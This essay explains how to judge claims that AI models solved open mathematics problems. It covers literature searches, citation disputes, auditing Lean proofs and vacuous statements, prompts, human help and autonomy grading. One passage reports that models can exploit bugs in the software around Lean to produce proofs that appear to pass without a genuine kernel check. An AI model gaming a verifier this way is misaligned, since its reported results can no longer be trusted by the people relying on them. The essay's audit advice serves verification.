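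The figure of 57 is not a count of open problems that AI solved by itself. Jiang and colleagues note that the wiki's categories overlap, that editors choose what to include, and that the underlying records mix full solutions with partial, incorrect and unverified ones. Bloom's site, which is also changing, still had 652 open problems in August 2026. Bloom picked 68 of them for their interest and difficulty when he and Tom Adamczewski built the benchmark *FrontierMath Erdős*. A problem chosen this way by an expert is less likely to have a forgotten solution than one picked at random from the list.

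### The unit-distance result

Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives about n^(1 + c/log log n) such pairs, where c is a positive constant. This exponent approaches 1 as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep it above 1 by a fixed amount. OpenAI's model disproved this by constructing arbitrarily large sets of points with at least n^(1 + ε) such pairs for a fixed ε > 0. In the simplified proof by Alon and colleagues, ε is only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any positive value refutes the conjecture.

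The construction generalizes Erdős's. His grid corresponds to the Gaussian integers, which are the numbers a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Some whole numbers are the sum of two squares in many ways, so many pairs of grid points are the same distance apart, and rescaling makes that distance 1. The model replaced the Gaussian integers with the integers of larger number systems, called number fields. It let the degree of these fields, which measures their size relative to the ordinary fractions, grow without limit.

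Alon and colleagues found precedents for the proof's main ingredients. The proof needs an infinite tower of number fields whose integers don't become too sparse as the degree grows, and a theorem of Golod and Shafarevich from the 1960s supplies one. Certain primes must also split into many factors in every field of the tower, and Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had already proved a stronger result of this kind. A counting argument then produces many numbers of absolute value 1, which become the unit distances. This argument resembles one by Ellenberg and Venkatesh.

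The nine mathematicians regard the use of fields of ever higher degree to count such numbers as new. Similar towers of fields had appeared in coding theory and sphere packing, but those subjects deal with high-dimensional spaces, where the idea is more natural than in the plane. Will Sawin, one of the nine, says specialists might have missed it because every fixed field gives the same bound that Erdős had as the number of points grows, so there is no sign that changing the field will help. Jacob Tsimerman had tried and failed to build a counterexample by varying the field while keeping its degree bounded. He had thought of letting the degree increase but found that daunting.

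The theorem was therefore new, and most of the method was in print but unused on this problem. Timothy Gowers suggests making such judgments more precise by asking for the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct the proof. If the hints take k bits and the expert then needs time t, the difficulty is roughly 2^k + t, because the expert could have tried every possible k-bit hint. The hints here might include looking for a counterexample and trying fields of increasing degree. Gowers guesses that the full set would be fairly short, and shorter than for Guth and Katz's celebrated proof on a related problem about distances. He admits this is speculation. Hindsight also makes hints look shorter, and Tsimerman warns that it is always tempting to call a finished proof obvious.

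Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, objected that the model's paper did not properly reference closely related ideas. She told Scientific American for *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* that it would be "professional malpractice" if a person knew those results and failed to credit them. A blog post, *Authorship in the AI Age*, describes the references section of OpenAI's paper as healthy. Both can be right, since a long list of references can still omit the most relevant work. People were also partly responsible for the omission. The model generated the mathematics in one go, but people then used OpenAI's Codex tool to improve the exposition and could have added the citations. Alon and colleagues discuss the earlier work at length in their paper.

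### The ten results of August 2026

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results from an internal version of its next major model, Astra. The company described the problems as open and said they "have seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". The second claim is much stronger, because people can make steady progress on a problem that remains open.

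One result concerned how densely equal balls can fill a space of very high dimension. Stephen Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, called it deeply impressive but complained about the credit. The best-known way of bounding the density, due to Cohn and Elkies, relies on finding a function with special properties. In its account of how the ideas came together, OpenAI presented applying the Mellin transform, a standard tool of analysis, to these functions as the first innovation. In *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?*, Miller (2026) pointed out that this step already featured prominently in a 2016 paper that he and a collaborator had written and OpenAI had not cited. The paper was the first result when he searched Google for the relevant terms.

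Miller went further in Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, arguing that OpenAI had effectively plagiarized his research and that the problem looked systematic.

The complaint about non-sofic groups was different. In mathematics, a group is a set with a rule for combining its elements. It is sofic if permutations of finite sets can approximate every finite part of its multiplication table as closely as one likes. For more than 25 years, nobody knew of a non-sofic group, until Astra's proof supplied one.

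The Rényi Institute (2026) explained how much of the proof rested on work by its researcher Gábor Kun. Kun had shown that, after small changes, the finite networks approximating certain groups split into well-connected pieces. He and Andreas Thom then showed that a good approximation on a single piece severely restricts which other groups can accompany it. Astra added a way to match the separate pieces and extract one approximation to which the Kun–Thom theorem applies. Astra then chose a group that violates the restriction, which gives a contradiction.

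OpenAI's manuscript named both earlier results as principal inputs. The Rényi Institute confirmed this, and its confirmation is more convincing because it has an interest in its own researcher's credit. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, also thought that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to attribute the ideas in the paper. But he objected to the press release for suggesting that humans had made no progress for a decade, since the two key papers dated from 2016 and 2019. Thom himself called the new argument "creative and at the same time elementary".

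OpenAI changed the wording of its announcement after these complaints. A spokesperson told Scientific American that the company was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates to the paper that week. Weisstein's MathWorld entry, *Soficity Conjecture*, dates a revision to 6 August but does not describe the changes, so it is unclear from the entry whether OpenAI credited Miller. On 16 August Miller wrote that he still had not received a reply.

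The Rényi Institute published its account on 4 August, two days before that revision, so OpenAI had credited Kun and Thom in the paper from early on. The fault in this case was in the publicity, whereas Miller's complaint is about the scholarship.

### Missing citations and copied ideas

Anyone can read both works and check whether the new paper fails to cite an idea from the earlier one. Accusing someone of copying means claiming that they got the idea from the earlier work, but two people can have the same idea independently. Even then, the later one should cite the earlier once somebody points it out. AGMAI's citation rule covers independent discoveries too, so a lab can correct the record without settling where the idea came from.

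Wood observes that when an author omits a related paper, mathematicians normally assume the author had not read it, because their norms require them to cite work that influenced them. This assumption doesn't carry over to a model that has learned from much of the published literature. Such a model may reproduce something from its training data without attribution, a danger Feng and colleagues call "subconscious plagiarism". They read Aletheia's reasoning for the four solutions that were later found in print and concluded that it had not taken them directly from the published versions, but they could not rule out that it had learned them during training.

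Because the passages were similar and the literature is small, Miller inferred that OpenAI had trained its models on his paper. The paper had been freely available online for ten years, so it was very plausibly in the training data. But that doesn't establish that the model drew on it, since a capable mathematician could also think of applying a standard transform to a well-known family of functions. The evidence is somewhat better for the unit-distance proof. Victor Wang, another of the nine mathematicians, thought the model's reasoning record likely showed that it had used the work of Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna. A judge can at least compare a proof with published papers, whereas the Navier–Stokes dispute includes a claim that private drafts influenced a model.

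Miller could not tell whether OpenAI had been careless or its models could not trace their own sources. Either way, the company could have found his paper with an ordinary search, so this uncertainty does not excuse the missing citation.

### Why an empty search is not proof

A literature search that finds no earlier solution shows only that the searchers did not find one in the places they looked. Feng and colleagues describe their classification as at best an upper bound on novelty. They think it plausible that people had already found all of the apparently new solutions, perhaps as special cases of broader theorems, but had not thought them worth publishing.

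Even the person who sets a problem can miss an existing solution. The organizers of First Proof tested their first set of questions on language models to make sure that no answers were available, but a partial proof for Martin Hairer's question soon surfaced. It had been on his own website, where he overlooked it, and the Wayback Machine had kept a copy.

Automated tools have the same limits. PriorProof, a tool that Jiang and colleagues discuss, tests whether a proof technique occurs in a dated collection of formal mathematics. Most mathematics has never been formalized, so a technique missing from the collection may still be common in ordinary papers.

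Poor writing also makes it harder to check whether a solution is new, because a reader who cannot pick out the main idea has little chance of searching for it in earlier work. Henry Yuen, an expert in quantum computing, examined another of the August results, on repeated quantum games. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he complained that the write-up dwelt on routine material and introduced the crucial step deep in the paper, as though it were obvious. He asked other experts whether they recognized the calculations.

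A literature search that finds no earlier solution is stronger evidence when many people have already looked at the problem. Noga Alon believes that every mathematician working in combinatorial geometry had thought about the unit-distance problem, so an unnoticed earlier disproof is very unlikely. An unnoticed solution is a real possibility for an obscure Erdős problem that perhaps one person has ever looked up. A claimant can make the search easier to judge by giving its date, the terms and databases used, and the specialists consulted.

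## What a computer-checked proof does and does not settle

If the claimant has published Lean code, an outsider can establish that the proof is correct without following the argument, but needs to know exactly what Lean has checked.

### How Lean checks a proof

A Lean file contains definitions, the statement of a theorem and a proof. Authors usually write the proof as a series of tactics, which are commands such as "split this into two cases" or "simplify this equation". Lean runs the tactics and assembles a proof term, which spells out every step of the derivation. A fairly small program called the kernel then checks the term and accepts it only if each step follows, by Lean's logical rules, from the axioms and from definitions and theorems the kernel has already checked.

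The kernel checks the finished term, so it makes no difference whether a mathematician or a language model wrote the tactics. Jiang and colleagues point out that tactics may be untrusted programs. A bad tactic can waste time or produce a term that the kernel rejects, but it cannot make a false step valid.

The kernel checks a proof of one exact statement, using particular axioms and particular versions of Lean and its libraries. The versions matter because changing a definition in Mathlib can change the meaning of code that uses it. Some definitions also follow conventions that surprise newcomers. In Mathlib, dividing a number by zero gives zero, and so does subtracting 3 from 2 in the natural numbers. A statement copied word for word from a textbook can therefore mean something slightly different in Lean.

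*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), an audit of Lean test sets, describes the kernel as the "trust boundary". When the kernel accepts a proof, the proof establishes the formal statement with mathematical certainty. The kernel can't check whether that statement matches the intended problem, because the original problem, written in ordinary language, is not part of its input.

### How an outsider can audit the code

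An audit has five steps:

1. Read the formal statement and every definition it relies on, and compare them with the original problem.
2. List the axioms. Lean does this in response to the command `#print axioms` followed by the theorem's name.
3. Look for placeholders. An author can write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, and Lean will compile the file with a warning. The gap then appears in the list of axioms as `sorryAx`.
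4. Rebuild everything from the source code, using the exact versions of Lean and its libraries that the claimant used.
5. Run comparator with a challenge file, to confirm that the code proves the agreed statement and uses only permitted axioms.

Reading the statement takes the most mathematical judgment, but the statement is often short. A million-line proof may have a ten-line statement, and the auditor can leave checking the proof to the kernel. The definitions used in the statement can add a lot more to read, particularly if the author wrote new ones instead of using Mathlib's.

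Most proofs that use Mathlib rely on no more than three axioms. `propext` lets an author treat logically equivalent propositions as equal, `Classical.choice` lets them pick an element from any nonempty collection, and `Quot.sound` lets them treat related objects as the same. Any other axiom needs an explanation, because an author could declare the hardest part of a theorem to be an axiom and prove the rest from it.

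Searching the files for the word "sorry" is not enough to verify a proof, because code with an extra axiom can also have a "sorry" count of zero. Quartz (2026) reported a count of zero for OpenAI's repository of its ten August results and took this to mean that every step was fully verified. The proofs do check, but the count alone could not have shown that. *OpenFrontiers* records text searches for such words in the Lean files it collects and warns that they are no substitute for a proof checker.

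*OpenFrontiers* uses a much stricter procedure for proofs submitted to it. It builds the theorem from a stored statement instead of the submitter's, allows only the three standard axioms, and runs each check in a fresh, isolated environment with no network access. A successful check adds a receipt to the submission but never changes the problem's status to solved.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* warns that models can find bugs in the software around Lean and produce proofs that appear to pass without a proper kernel check. Rebuilding the proof in a clean environment guards against this, as does checking it with a second kernel written by other people.

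Comparator automates much of the audit. The Lean formalization leaderboard, which ranks AI systems on hard formalization problems, uses it to verify every submission. But if the claimant wrote the challenge file, an outsider still needs to read it, because comparator will approve a proof of a wrong statement if the file contains the same statement.

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose somebody wants to state Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A number n is even if n = 2k for *some* whole number k. The author writes "for every k" (∀ k) by mistake:

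```lean
theorem goldbach (n : ℕ) (big : 2 < n) (even : ∀ k : ℕ, n = 2 * k) :
    ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ n = p + q := by
  exfalso
  have h := even 0
  omega
```

The theorem now assumes that n is greater than 2 and that n equals 2k for every k. No number satisfies the second hypothesis, because k = 0 would make n equal to 0 and k = 1 would make it equal to 2. In the proof, setting k = 0 gives n = 0, which contradicts the first hypothesis. Any statement follows from a contradiction, including the existence of the two primes.

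The kernel would accept this proof, which contains no `sorry`, needs no unusual axioms and would compile on anybody's computer. But it shows nothing about 4, 6 or any other even number, so mathematicians call the theorem vacuous.

An auditor can find the mistake with either of two simple tests. One is to try an ordinary case, such as n = 4, and see that it does not satisfy the hypotheses. The other is to replace the conclusion with something absurd, such as 0 = 1, and see that the same proof still works. This proof fails once "for every k" is corrected to "for some k".

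*OpenFrontiers* used similar automated tests on its 200 benchmark statements. For solved yes-or-no questions, it ran automated provers on each statement twice, once with the correct answer filled in and once with the wrong one. The provers did not prove or refute any of these versions, which suggests that the statements have no trivial flaws of this sort. For 50 of the solved problems, it also had full proofs of the formal statements. These are better evidence because they would probably have exposed a contradictory or false version.

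### How often formal statements go wrong

The benchmark audit raised 4,833 flags but mechanically certified only 398 issues. A flag marks something that looks wrong, and somebody still has to judge whether it is. For example, a flagged subtraction of natural numbers may be a mistake, or the author may have excluded the troublesome case elsewhere. An issue is certified when a computer has confirmed the defect, for instance by proving that a statement is false or that its hypotheses contradict each other.

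The 398 defects certified by computer are a minimum, so the share of the 4,833 warnings that were justified could be higher than about 8%. A computer can certify only certain defects. It cannot certify that a true and meaningful formal statement concerns the wrong problem, because the intended problem exists only in words. People have to judge how many of the other warnings identify real defects.

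Expert review catches many mistakes, but not all. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes how a team formalized 50 theorems from that journal by hand and reviewed each one. The team then used Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to search for errors, and checked the models' findings by hand. The search found nothing mathematically significant for 32 papers and mistakes in the Lean statement for 11. The other seven papers had themselves omitted an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the published theorem was false.

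More than a fifth of these statements were still wrong after human experts had reviewed them. The team fixed all the problems before releasing the dataset. The seven faulty papers complicate target fidelity, because in those cases a word-for-word translation into Lean would have produced a false theorem. An auditor who finds an extra hypothesis in the Lean code should therefore check whether the original statement needed it before concluding that somebody made the problem easier.

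A larger collection, FormalConjectures, had 3,604 formal statements by 2 October 2026 and had merged 511 corrections to statements that were formalized incorrectly. Some statements may have needed more than one correction, so this is not an error rate either, but it does show that misstatements are common enough for outsiders to check for them routinely. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of AI-written formalizations, similarly warns that although Lean's kernel has checked the code and it contains no `sorry`, people still need to verify that the formal statements match the papers and that the code correctly states the major theorems it cites.

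### Results that stop short of the famous problem

A formal statement can also match its author's intent exactly and still fall short of the problem reported in the headlines. One example is a theorem in OpenAI's October 2026 collection about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function.

The zeros that matter all lie in the vertical strip of the complex plane where the real part of s is between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis is that they all lie on the center line, Re(s) = 1/2. Since the zeros are symmetric about that line, the hypothesis is equivalent to there being none with Re(s) > 1/2. OpenAI's theorem rules out zeros with Re(s) > 7/8 and, by symmetry, those in the strip with Re(s) < 1/8. Zeros could still lie off the line in the remaining three quarters of the strip.

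In Lean, the statements of OpenAI's theorem and the Riemann hypothesis can differ by a single number. The kernel will accept a correct proof of either, but they have very different consequences. The number of primes below x differs from the predicted value by at most roughly x^(7/8) under OpenAI's theorem, and by at most roughly x^(1/2) under the Riemann hypothesis. If x is 10²⁴, those bounds are about 10²¹ and 10¹², ignoring smaller factors.

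*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the Lean statement of OpenAI's theorem is only nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, so it leaves little room for tricks. An outsider had also repeated the check. The theorem was a major advance because mathematicians could previously exclude zeros only from a narrowing sliver at the edge of the strip. According to Quanta's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), human experts have also unpacked this proof, which they have not done for other recent AI proofs. None of this made the theorem a proof of the Riemann hypothesis; that proof followed only in November.

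The Hodge conjecture is a similar case. It states that, for smooth shapes defined by polynomial equations in complex projective space, certain features of their topology all come from smaller shapes of the same sort. OpenAI's October result was for abelian varieties with complex multiplication. An abelian variety is a shape whose points can be added together, and those with complex multiplication have an unusually large number of symmetries. The general conjecture covers every smooth projective variety, most of which are not abelian varieties.

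The tests for a vacuous theorem would not reveal this gap, because CM abelian varieties exist, so the hypothesis can hold. Only someone who knows the general conjecture would recognize "CM" as a serious restriction. A special case may still be worth announcing if the announcement states the restriction as prominently as the name of the conjecture.

Lean code can also cover only some of the claims made for a result. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a partial catalogue of the October release, groups related papers into families and puts a "Lean" badge on each family for which OpenAI had published a formalization. One family contains a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve approximately. It also includes papers on several consequences of the conjecture, such as limits on approximating Max-Cut and Vertex Cover, two standard problems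 about networks. These papers prove their results without using the conjecture, so checking the proof of the conjecture would not check them. The family has one badge, and a reader has to open the Lean documentation to learn which theorems it applies to.

### How much of the October collection had formal proofs

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers covering 372 problems. Four days later, Leech and colleagues reported that 42% came with a complete Lean certificate, which would be about 156 of the problems. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* gives a lower figure, about a third of the results.

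Part of the difference may arise because some people count problems and others count papers. A problem with three papers can have Lean code for just one of them, so the share of problems with Lean code will tend to be higher than the share of papers. If each of the 290 theorems with Lean code in Xena's count belongs to a different paper, they cover 40% of the 722 papers. Excluding the roughly 38 mismatched theorems lowers the share to 35%, close to Quanta's figure. The share also depends on the date of the count, because OpenAI said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it would add formalizations as it obtained them.

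By any of these counts, more than half of the collection had no formal proof when it appeared. OpenAI warned in the repository that "some of the unformalized results could have issues."

On 7 October, a day after releasing 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three preprints because of a sign error (a plus where there should have been a minus, or the reverse). Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. One of the three dealt with the Hodge conjecture for certain abelian varieties of dimension eight.

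If OpenAI had tried to formalize the faulty argument, the kernel would have rejected the step that the wrong sign made false. The other two papers could have passed a check only by assuming the first paper's result. That assumption would have appeared among the hypotheses or axioms, which is another reason to list them.

The same risk applies to other results in the collection that build on one another. The 62-page proof about Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether an algorithm can decide if an equation has a solution in fractions, depends on two other new papers in the collection. On 10 October, Leech and colleagues described both as unconfirmed. By then, OpenAI had withdrawn the three papers and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues regard as normal for research at this level. The small number of withdrawals is weak evidence that the papers nobody had yet read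 closely are correct.

### From the Kepler conjecture to checks in days

Long before AI produced any proofs, mathematicians faced one they could not fully referee. Kepler conjectured that no arrangement of equal-sized balls in space is denser than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998 that combined hundreds of pages of argument with extensive computer calculations. After years of work, the referees reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not verify all the calculations. The *Annals of Mathematics* still published it in 2005.

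Hales responded by organizing a project to produce a formal proof, which his team completed in 2014 using the proof assistants HOL Light and Isabelle. The formal proof settled the remaining doubt about correctness. The project took more than a decade, and Jiang and colleagues cite it as an example of how much expert effort such projects required.

AI has since made the process much faster. Quanta Magazine reports that in September 2026, Anthropic announced a formalization of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A swarm of AI agents had written its roughly 13 million lines of code in 11 days, and experts concluded that it worked. By November the company could do the same in 30 hours. In 2013, Harald Helfgott had announced a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. That proof eventually filled more than 500 pages, and it had a formal version by 10 November 2026.

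Fast, large-scale formalization can still go wrong. In May, Meta claimed to have formalized 26 mathematics textbooks, but the result contained many errors. Even so, cost is now a much weaker excuse for announcing a famous theorem without a formal proof, especially for a company that can run thousands of agents.

### Why the code does not identify the discoverer

Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, describes a formally verified proof as one "whose correctness no longer depends on the reputation or the diligence of its author". For the same reason, verification provides no evidence about the author, so it did not settle how much Claude contributed to the Riemann hypothesis proof.

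The system that writes the Lean code isn't necessarily the one that found the argument. Claude's agents wrote the 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem, but Andrew Wiles had proved it in the 1990s, with help from Richard Taylor. Nobody would credit Claude with the discovery, because this history is well known. Outsiders have no such history when a lab announces a new theorem. They may be able to guess from the code's style that a machine wrote it, but the style doesn't show where the ideas came from.

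The Lean code for OpenAI's August results contains no record of the search, the failed attempts or any suggestions people made. OpenAI says its model found the arguments, people then used the same model to turn them into manuscripts, and the model wrote the Lean proofs only after that. Human authors can fill in some of this history by describing their false starts and what led them to the idea, but Tao finds current AI tools "quite opaque about their own problem-solving process", particularly when a company keeps the workings of its model secret.

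## Prompts and human help

The prompt is the first evidence for a claim that an AI worked autonomously, and three of the four standards proposed in 2026 require claimants to publish it. A judge then has to work out how much of the solution the prompt already contained.

The person who writes a prompt can name a method, supply a lemma, rule out approaches that fail, or say whether the conjecture is true. Gowers's idea of counting hints in bits gives a rough way to compare these. Saying whether a conjecture is true takes one bit, and picking one method from eight plausible ones takes three. A lemma that few people would have guessed can take many more, even if it fits on one line. In *From Formulation to Articulation*, a study of AI-assisted work in information theory, Tian and Narayanan (2026) say that the length of a lemma supplied by an AI does not measure its importance. The same is true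 of lemmas that people supply.

People can also help without changing the prompt. Somebody chooses the problem, and may choose one that looks solvable. Somebody may also pick the best of several outputs. If a model succeeds in 5% of its runs, there is a 64% chance that at least one run in 20 succeeds, so a person who can recognize a correct proof can make an unreliable model look fairly reliable. A person who corrects an error contributes mathematics, and even "try again" tells the model that its last answer was wrong. Somebody may also rewrite the proof, which can fill a gap in the argument as well as improve the prose.

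Human help is hard to reconstruct afterward. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* warns that results may depend on fine details of the first prompt and the follow-ups. OpenAI staff worked by hand with models on the First Proof problems in February 2026, and the company later published an appendix of prompt patterns meant to simulate those interactions. The appendix shows what kind of help the staff gave, but not the exact prompts that preceded a particular proof.

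### The cycle double cover prompt

A cycle double cover is a collection of loops in a network that together use every edge exactly twice. The conjecture was that every network has one unless it contains a bridge, an edge whose removal would disconnect part of the network. In July 2026 OpenAI released its proof with the two-page *Prompt used for “A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture”*. The table sorts the prompt's instructions by how much mathematics they contain.

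| Part of the prompt | What OpenAI wrote | Mathematical help |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Exact definitions, covering parallel edges and disconnected networks | Removes ambiguity |
| Answer | Assume that a complete proof exists | Says the conjecture is true |
| Approaches | Eleven items to explore, among them flows, embeddings and structural induction | Includes the kind that worked, without singling it out |
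| Pitfalls | Seven things to check in every candidate proof | Rules out tempting false proofs |
| Organization | Up to 64 agents at once, working independently at first, with some assigned to attack each proof | None directly |
| Persistence | Spend at least eight hours; do not return partial results or answer that the problem is open | None directly |

A judge can compare the prompt with the proof to see what the model had to find itself. Proving the result for networks with three edges at every vertex is enough. By a known theorem, one can label each edge of such a network with a nonzero string of three binary digits so that the three labels at every vertex add up to zero. This labeling is called a flow. The model replaced each label with a pair of strings that differ by that label. The goal was for every string to occur either twice or not at all around each vertex. The edges whose pairs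 contain a given string would then form loops, and since each edge has two strings, the loops would cover each edge twice.

Choosing suitable pairs around one vertex is easy, but the choices at the two ends of an edge may disagree. Requiring them to agree gives a system of linear equations, which the model proved always has a solution. Carmesin confirms in *The cycle double cover theorem* that the proof is correct.

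The prompt contains neither the pairs of strings nor the linear equations. The closest it comes is including "algebraic viewpoints" and "flow formulations" in the list of things to explore. The literature is a more likely source of help. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*, Thomas Bloom traced the core ideas to at least a 1983 paper by Bermond, Jackson and Jaeger, which OpenAI had not cited. He suspected that people had missed the proof because the most natural labeling fails without a small, counterintuitive change.

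The instruction to assume that a proof exists was risky, since nobody knew whether the conjecture was true. It kept the model from searching for counterexamples or replying that the problem was open. On the unit-distance problem, where the conjecture turned out to be false, the same instruction would have led the model to search for a proof that doesn't exist.

Experts interpreted the rest of the prompt differently. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that most of it was there to make the model put in the necessary effort. Boldt thought that experts who knew the conjecture's pitfalls must have written it. That is plausible, but OpenAI's staff could also have compiled the list of pitfalls from the model's earlier false proofs, in which case those failures were part of the work. The prompt may also have begun as a template for other problems, since it forbids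 searching for a solution to "this exact conjecture or benchmark".

The prompt document names the model, GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, but gives no dated build or settings. It also refers to a harness feature, "multiagent v2", without describing it. OpenAI's *A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture* attributes the proof entirely to the model and says the write-up was done with the company's Codex tool. Neither document includes a log of the run, so outsiders cannot tell how many prompts OpenAI had tried before this one, whether anyone stepped in during the run, or what the agents wrote to one another.

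A prompt doesn't reliably show what the model did. OpenAI told the model in the prompt to work for at least eight hours, but The Decoder reports that it finished in just under one hour.

### One prompt from an amateur

In April 2026 Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, gave GPT-5.4 Pro problem 1196 from Bloom's list of Erdős problems. The problem concerns primitive sets, sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. The score of such a set is the sum of 1/(a log a) over its members a. Erdős and two colleagues had conjectured that the score can exceed 1 only by an amount that shrinks toward zero as the smallest member grows. The best earlier upper bound on the score, for sets whose members are all large, was about 1.399.

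Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) reports that Price entered the problem "without other information". This is nearly right, but his prompt also included instructions. A commenter in pr337h4m's forum thread *Amateur armed with ChatGPT solves an Erdős problem* copied out the prompt, with a placeholder for the problem, and linked to the conversation. Price told the model not to search the internet, called the task a test of creative proof-writing, asked for a proof or a disproof, and said that the argument might need new elements. The model's reasoning ran for 80 minutes.

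These instructions may have encouraged the model to try something unusual, but they do not include a method or indicate which answer is right. The model's argument uses a random walk. From a number n, the walk moves to n/q with probability log p/log n, where q is a power of a prime p and q divides n. It repeats this step until it reaches 1. Every number on the walk divides the ones before it, so a primitive set can contain at most one of them. The probabilities that the walk visits each member of the set therefore add up to at most 1, which leads to the bound on the score.

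In *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (2026), Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues credit the model's output with suggesting this method, which they think mathematicians had overlooked since 1935. Tao told Scientific American (*An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*) that everyone who had worked on the problem began with the same standard moves. An expert who put those moves into the prompt might have made the model less likely to succeed.

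Human help was more important after the model had answered. Price did not know the problem's history. He sent the output to Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, who realized it was special and alerted experts. The model had spent another half hour turning its solution into a paper, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*. But Jared Duker Lichtman, who had tried to prove the conjecture himself, called the raw proof quite poor and said an expert had to work out what it meant. He and Tao then shortened the proof.

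A judge needs to compare the raw output with the final version to tell whether people explained the proof or repaired it in this case. The later paper by Alexeev and colleagues sets a good example on a smaller point, the credit for one formula. A footnote records who conjectured that such a formula existed, who proved it, and which two people found it independently.

### When there is only the author's word

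Authors often publish neither the prompt nor the conversation. *Graph Puzzles III.1* (Ulyanov, 2026) proves a conjecture of Sabidussi's about networks in which every vertex has an even number of edges, at least four. The conjecture says that for any closed route that uses every edge once, one can divide the edges into loops so that no loop contains two edges that are consecutive on the route.

Ulyanov credits the proof essentially to GPT 5.6 Pro. He reports two iterations of a prompt similar to OpenAI's cycle double cover prompt, with "a couple of additional hints", but does not say what they were.

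Ulyanov's description of the hints leaves open whether they helped a little or a lot. The proof colors the edges so that consecutive edges on the route have different colors and each vertex has an even number of edges of each color. Alternating two colors along the route works if every vertex has four edges, but a vertex with six would get three of each color. The proof therefore uses four colors and shows that the number of suitable choices is odd, so at least one exists. "Check vertices with six edges" would be a modest hint, whereas "use four colors and show that the count is odd" would give away much of the argument.

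His statement is still more useful than the word "AI-assisted" alone, because he identifies the model and admits that it received hints. That admission also makes the statement more credible, since an author trying to exaggerate the model's role would have left out the hints.

### Scales for grading autonomy

Jiang and colleagues prefer a history of interventions to a label. They describe two projects that used Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia. The record of one, on quantities called eigenweights, separates the mathematics, which the agent reportedly generated, from the rewriting and the introduction, which people did. In the other, the authors credit the agent with the original solution to a problem of Erdős and Graham, but say that people and AI produced most of the remaining material together. A single grade for the whole paper would not show that the agent's role in the solution differed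 from its role in the rest.

Tian and Narayanan divide research into four stages and grade each separately. They grade verification on two scales, because checking an argument is different from checking a computation.

| Stage | Levels |
|---|---|
| Formulation (F) | F-0: people set the problem. F-1: AI refines it. F-2: AI originates it. |
| Solution (S) | S-0: direct prompting, perhaps with brief follow-ups. S-1: sustained exchange with people. S-2: a harness or agents. |
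| Verification of reasoning (A) | A-0: no complete check. A-1: check by the authors or collaborators. A-2: check by an independent expert. A-3: check by a proof assistant. |
| Verification of computation (N) | N-0: none needed. N-1: ordinary numerical evidence. N-2: a rigorous certificate. N-3: a certificate that somebody has replayed independently or a proof assistant has checked. |
| Articulation (T) | T-0: AI writes the final text. T-1: authors revise AI text. T-2: people lead the writing. |

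An asterisk marks an inferred grade, and a dash means that a result's authors disclosed too little to grade. All 24 entries in the table are F-0. For the solution stage, 11 have a dash and another five have only an inferred grade. In one of the ungraded cases, Gu and Sellke credited GPT-5.5 Pro with finding a counterexample but did not make clear whether it took one prompt or a long conversation.

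The S levels describe a way of working and do not rank autonomy. Price's single prompt would be S-0 and the cycle double cover run S-2, yet no human hint after the start appears in either disclosure. An S-2 run could also include constant human steering. Tian and Narayanan reject percentage splits between people and AI because measuring by time, text or originality would give different figures.

### One log, two judges

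A log of interventions makes grading easier but doesn't remove every disagreement. Suppose a mathematician keeps this one while working with a model on a conjecture about networks:

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 09:00 | Gave the model the conjecture and asked for a proof or a disproof. |
| 10:10 | Replied: "Lemma 2 fails for disconnected networks." |
| 11:00 | Asked for five fresh attempts and kept the third. |
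| 11:40 | Wrote: "Could you show that the number of solutions is odd?" |
| 12:30 | Received a complete proof. |
| Next day | Checked every step, rewrote the introduction and reordered the lemmas. |

On Tian and Narayanan's scales, any judge would give F-0 for a problem that a person supplied, A-1 for the author's complete check and N-0 for a proof without computations. The solution stage is harder to rate. One judge might choose S-0, which allows brief follow-ups, because there were three short messages in a morning. Another might choose S-1 because it covers what the mathematician did, which was to find an error, select a direction and suggest a technique. They could also disagree about whether reordering the lemmas changes the text's rating from T-1 to T-2.

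In one real case, two experts checked a counterexample to a conjecture about broadcast channels but had also guided the search for it, so Tian and Narayanan recorded the verification as "A-1/A-2".

The most important disagreement is about the mathematician's question at 11:40. If the model was already counting solutions in its third attempt, the question was a nudge. Otherwise, the mathematician may have supplied the main idea. The judges could check the model's reasoning record or run the model again without the question.

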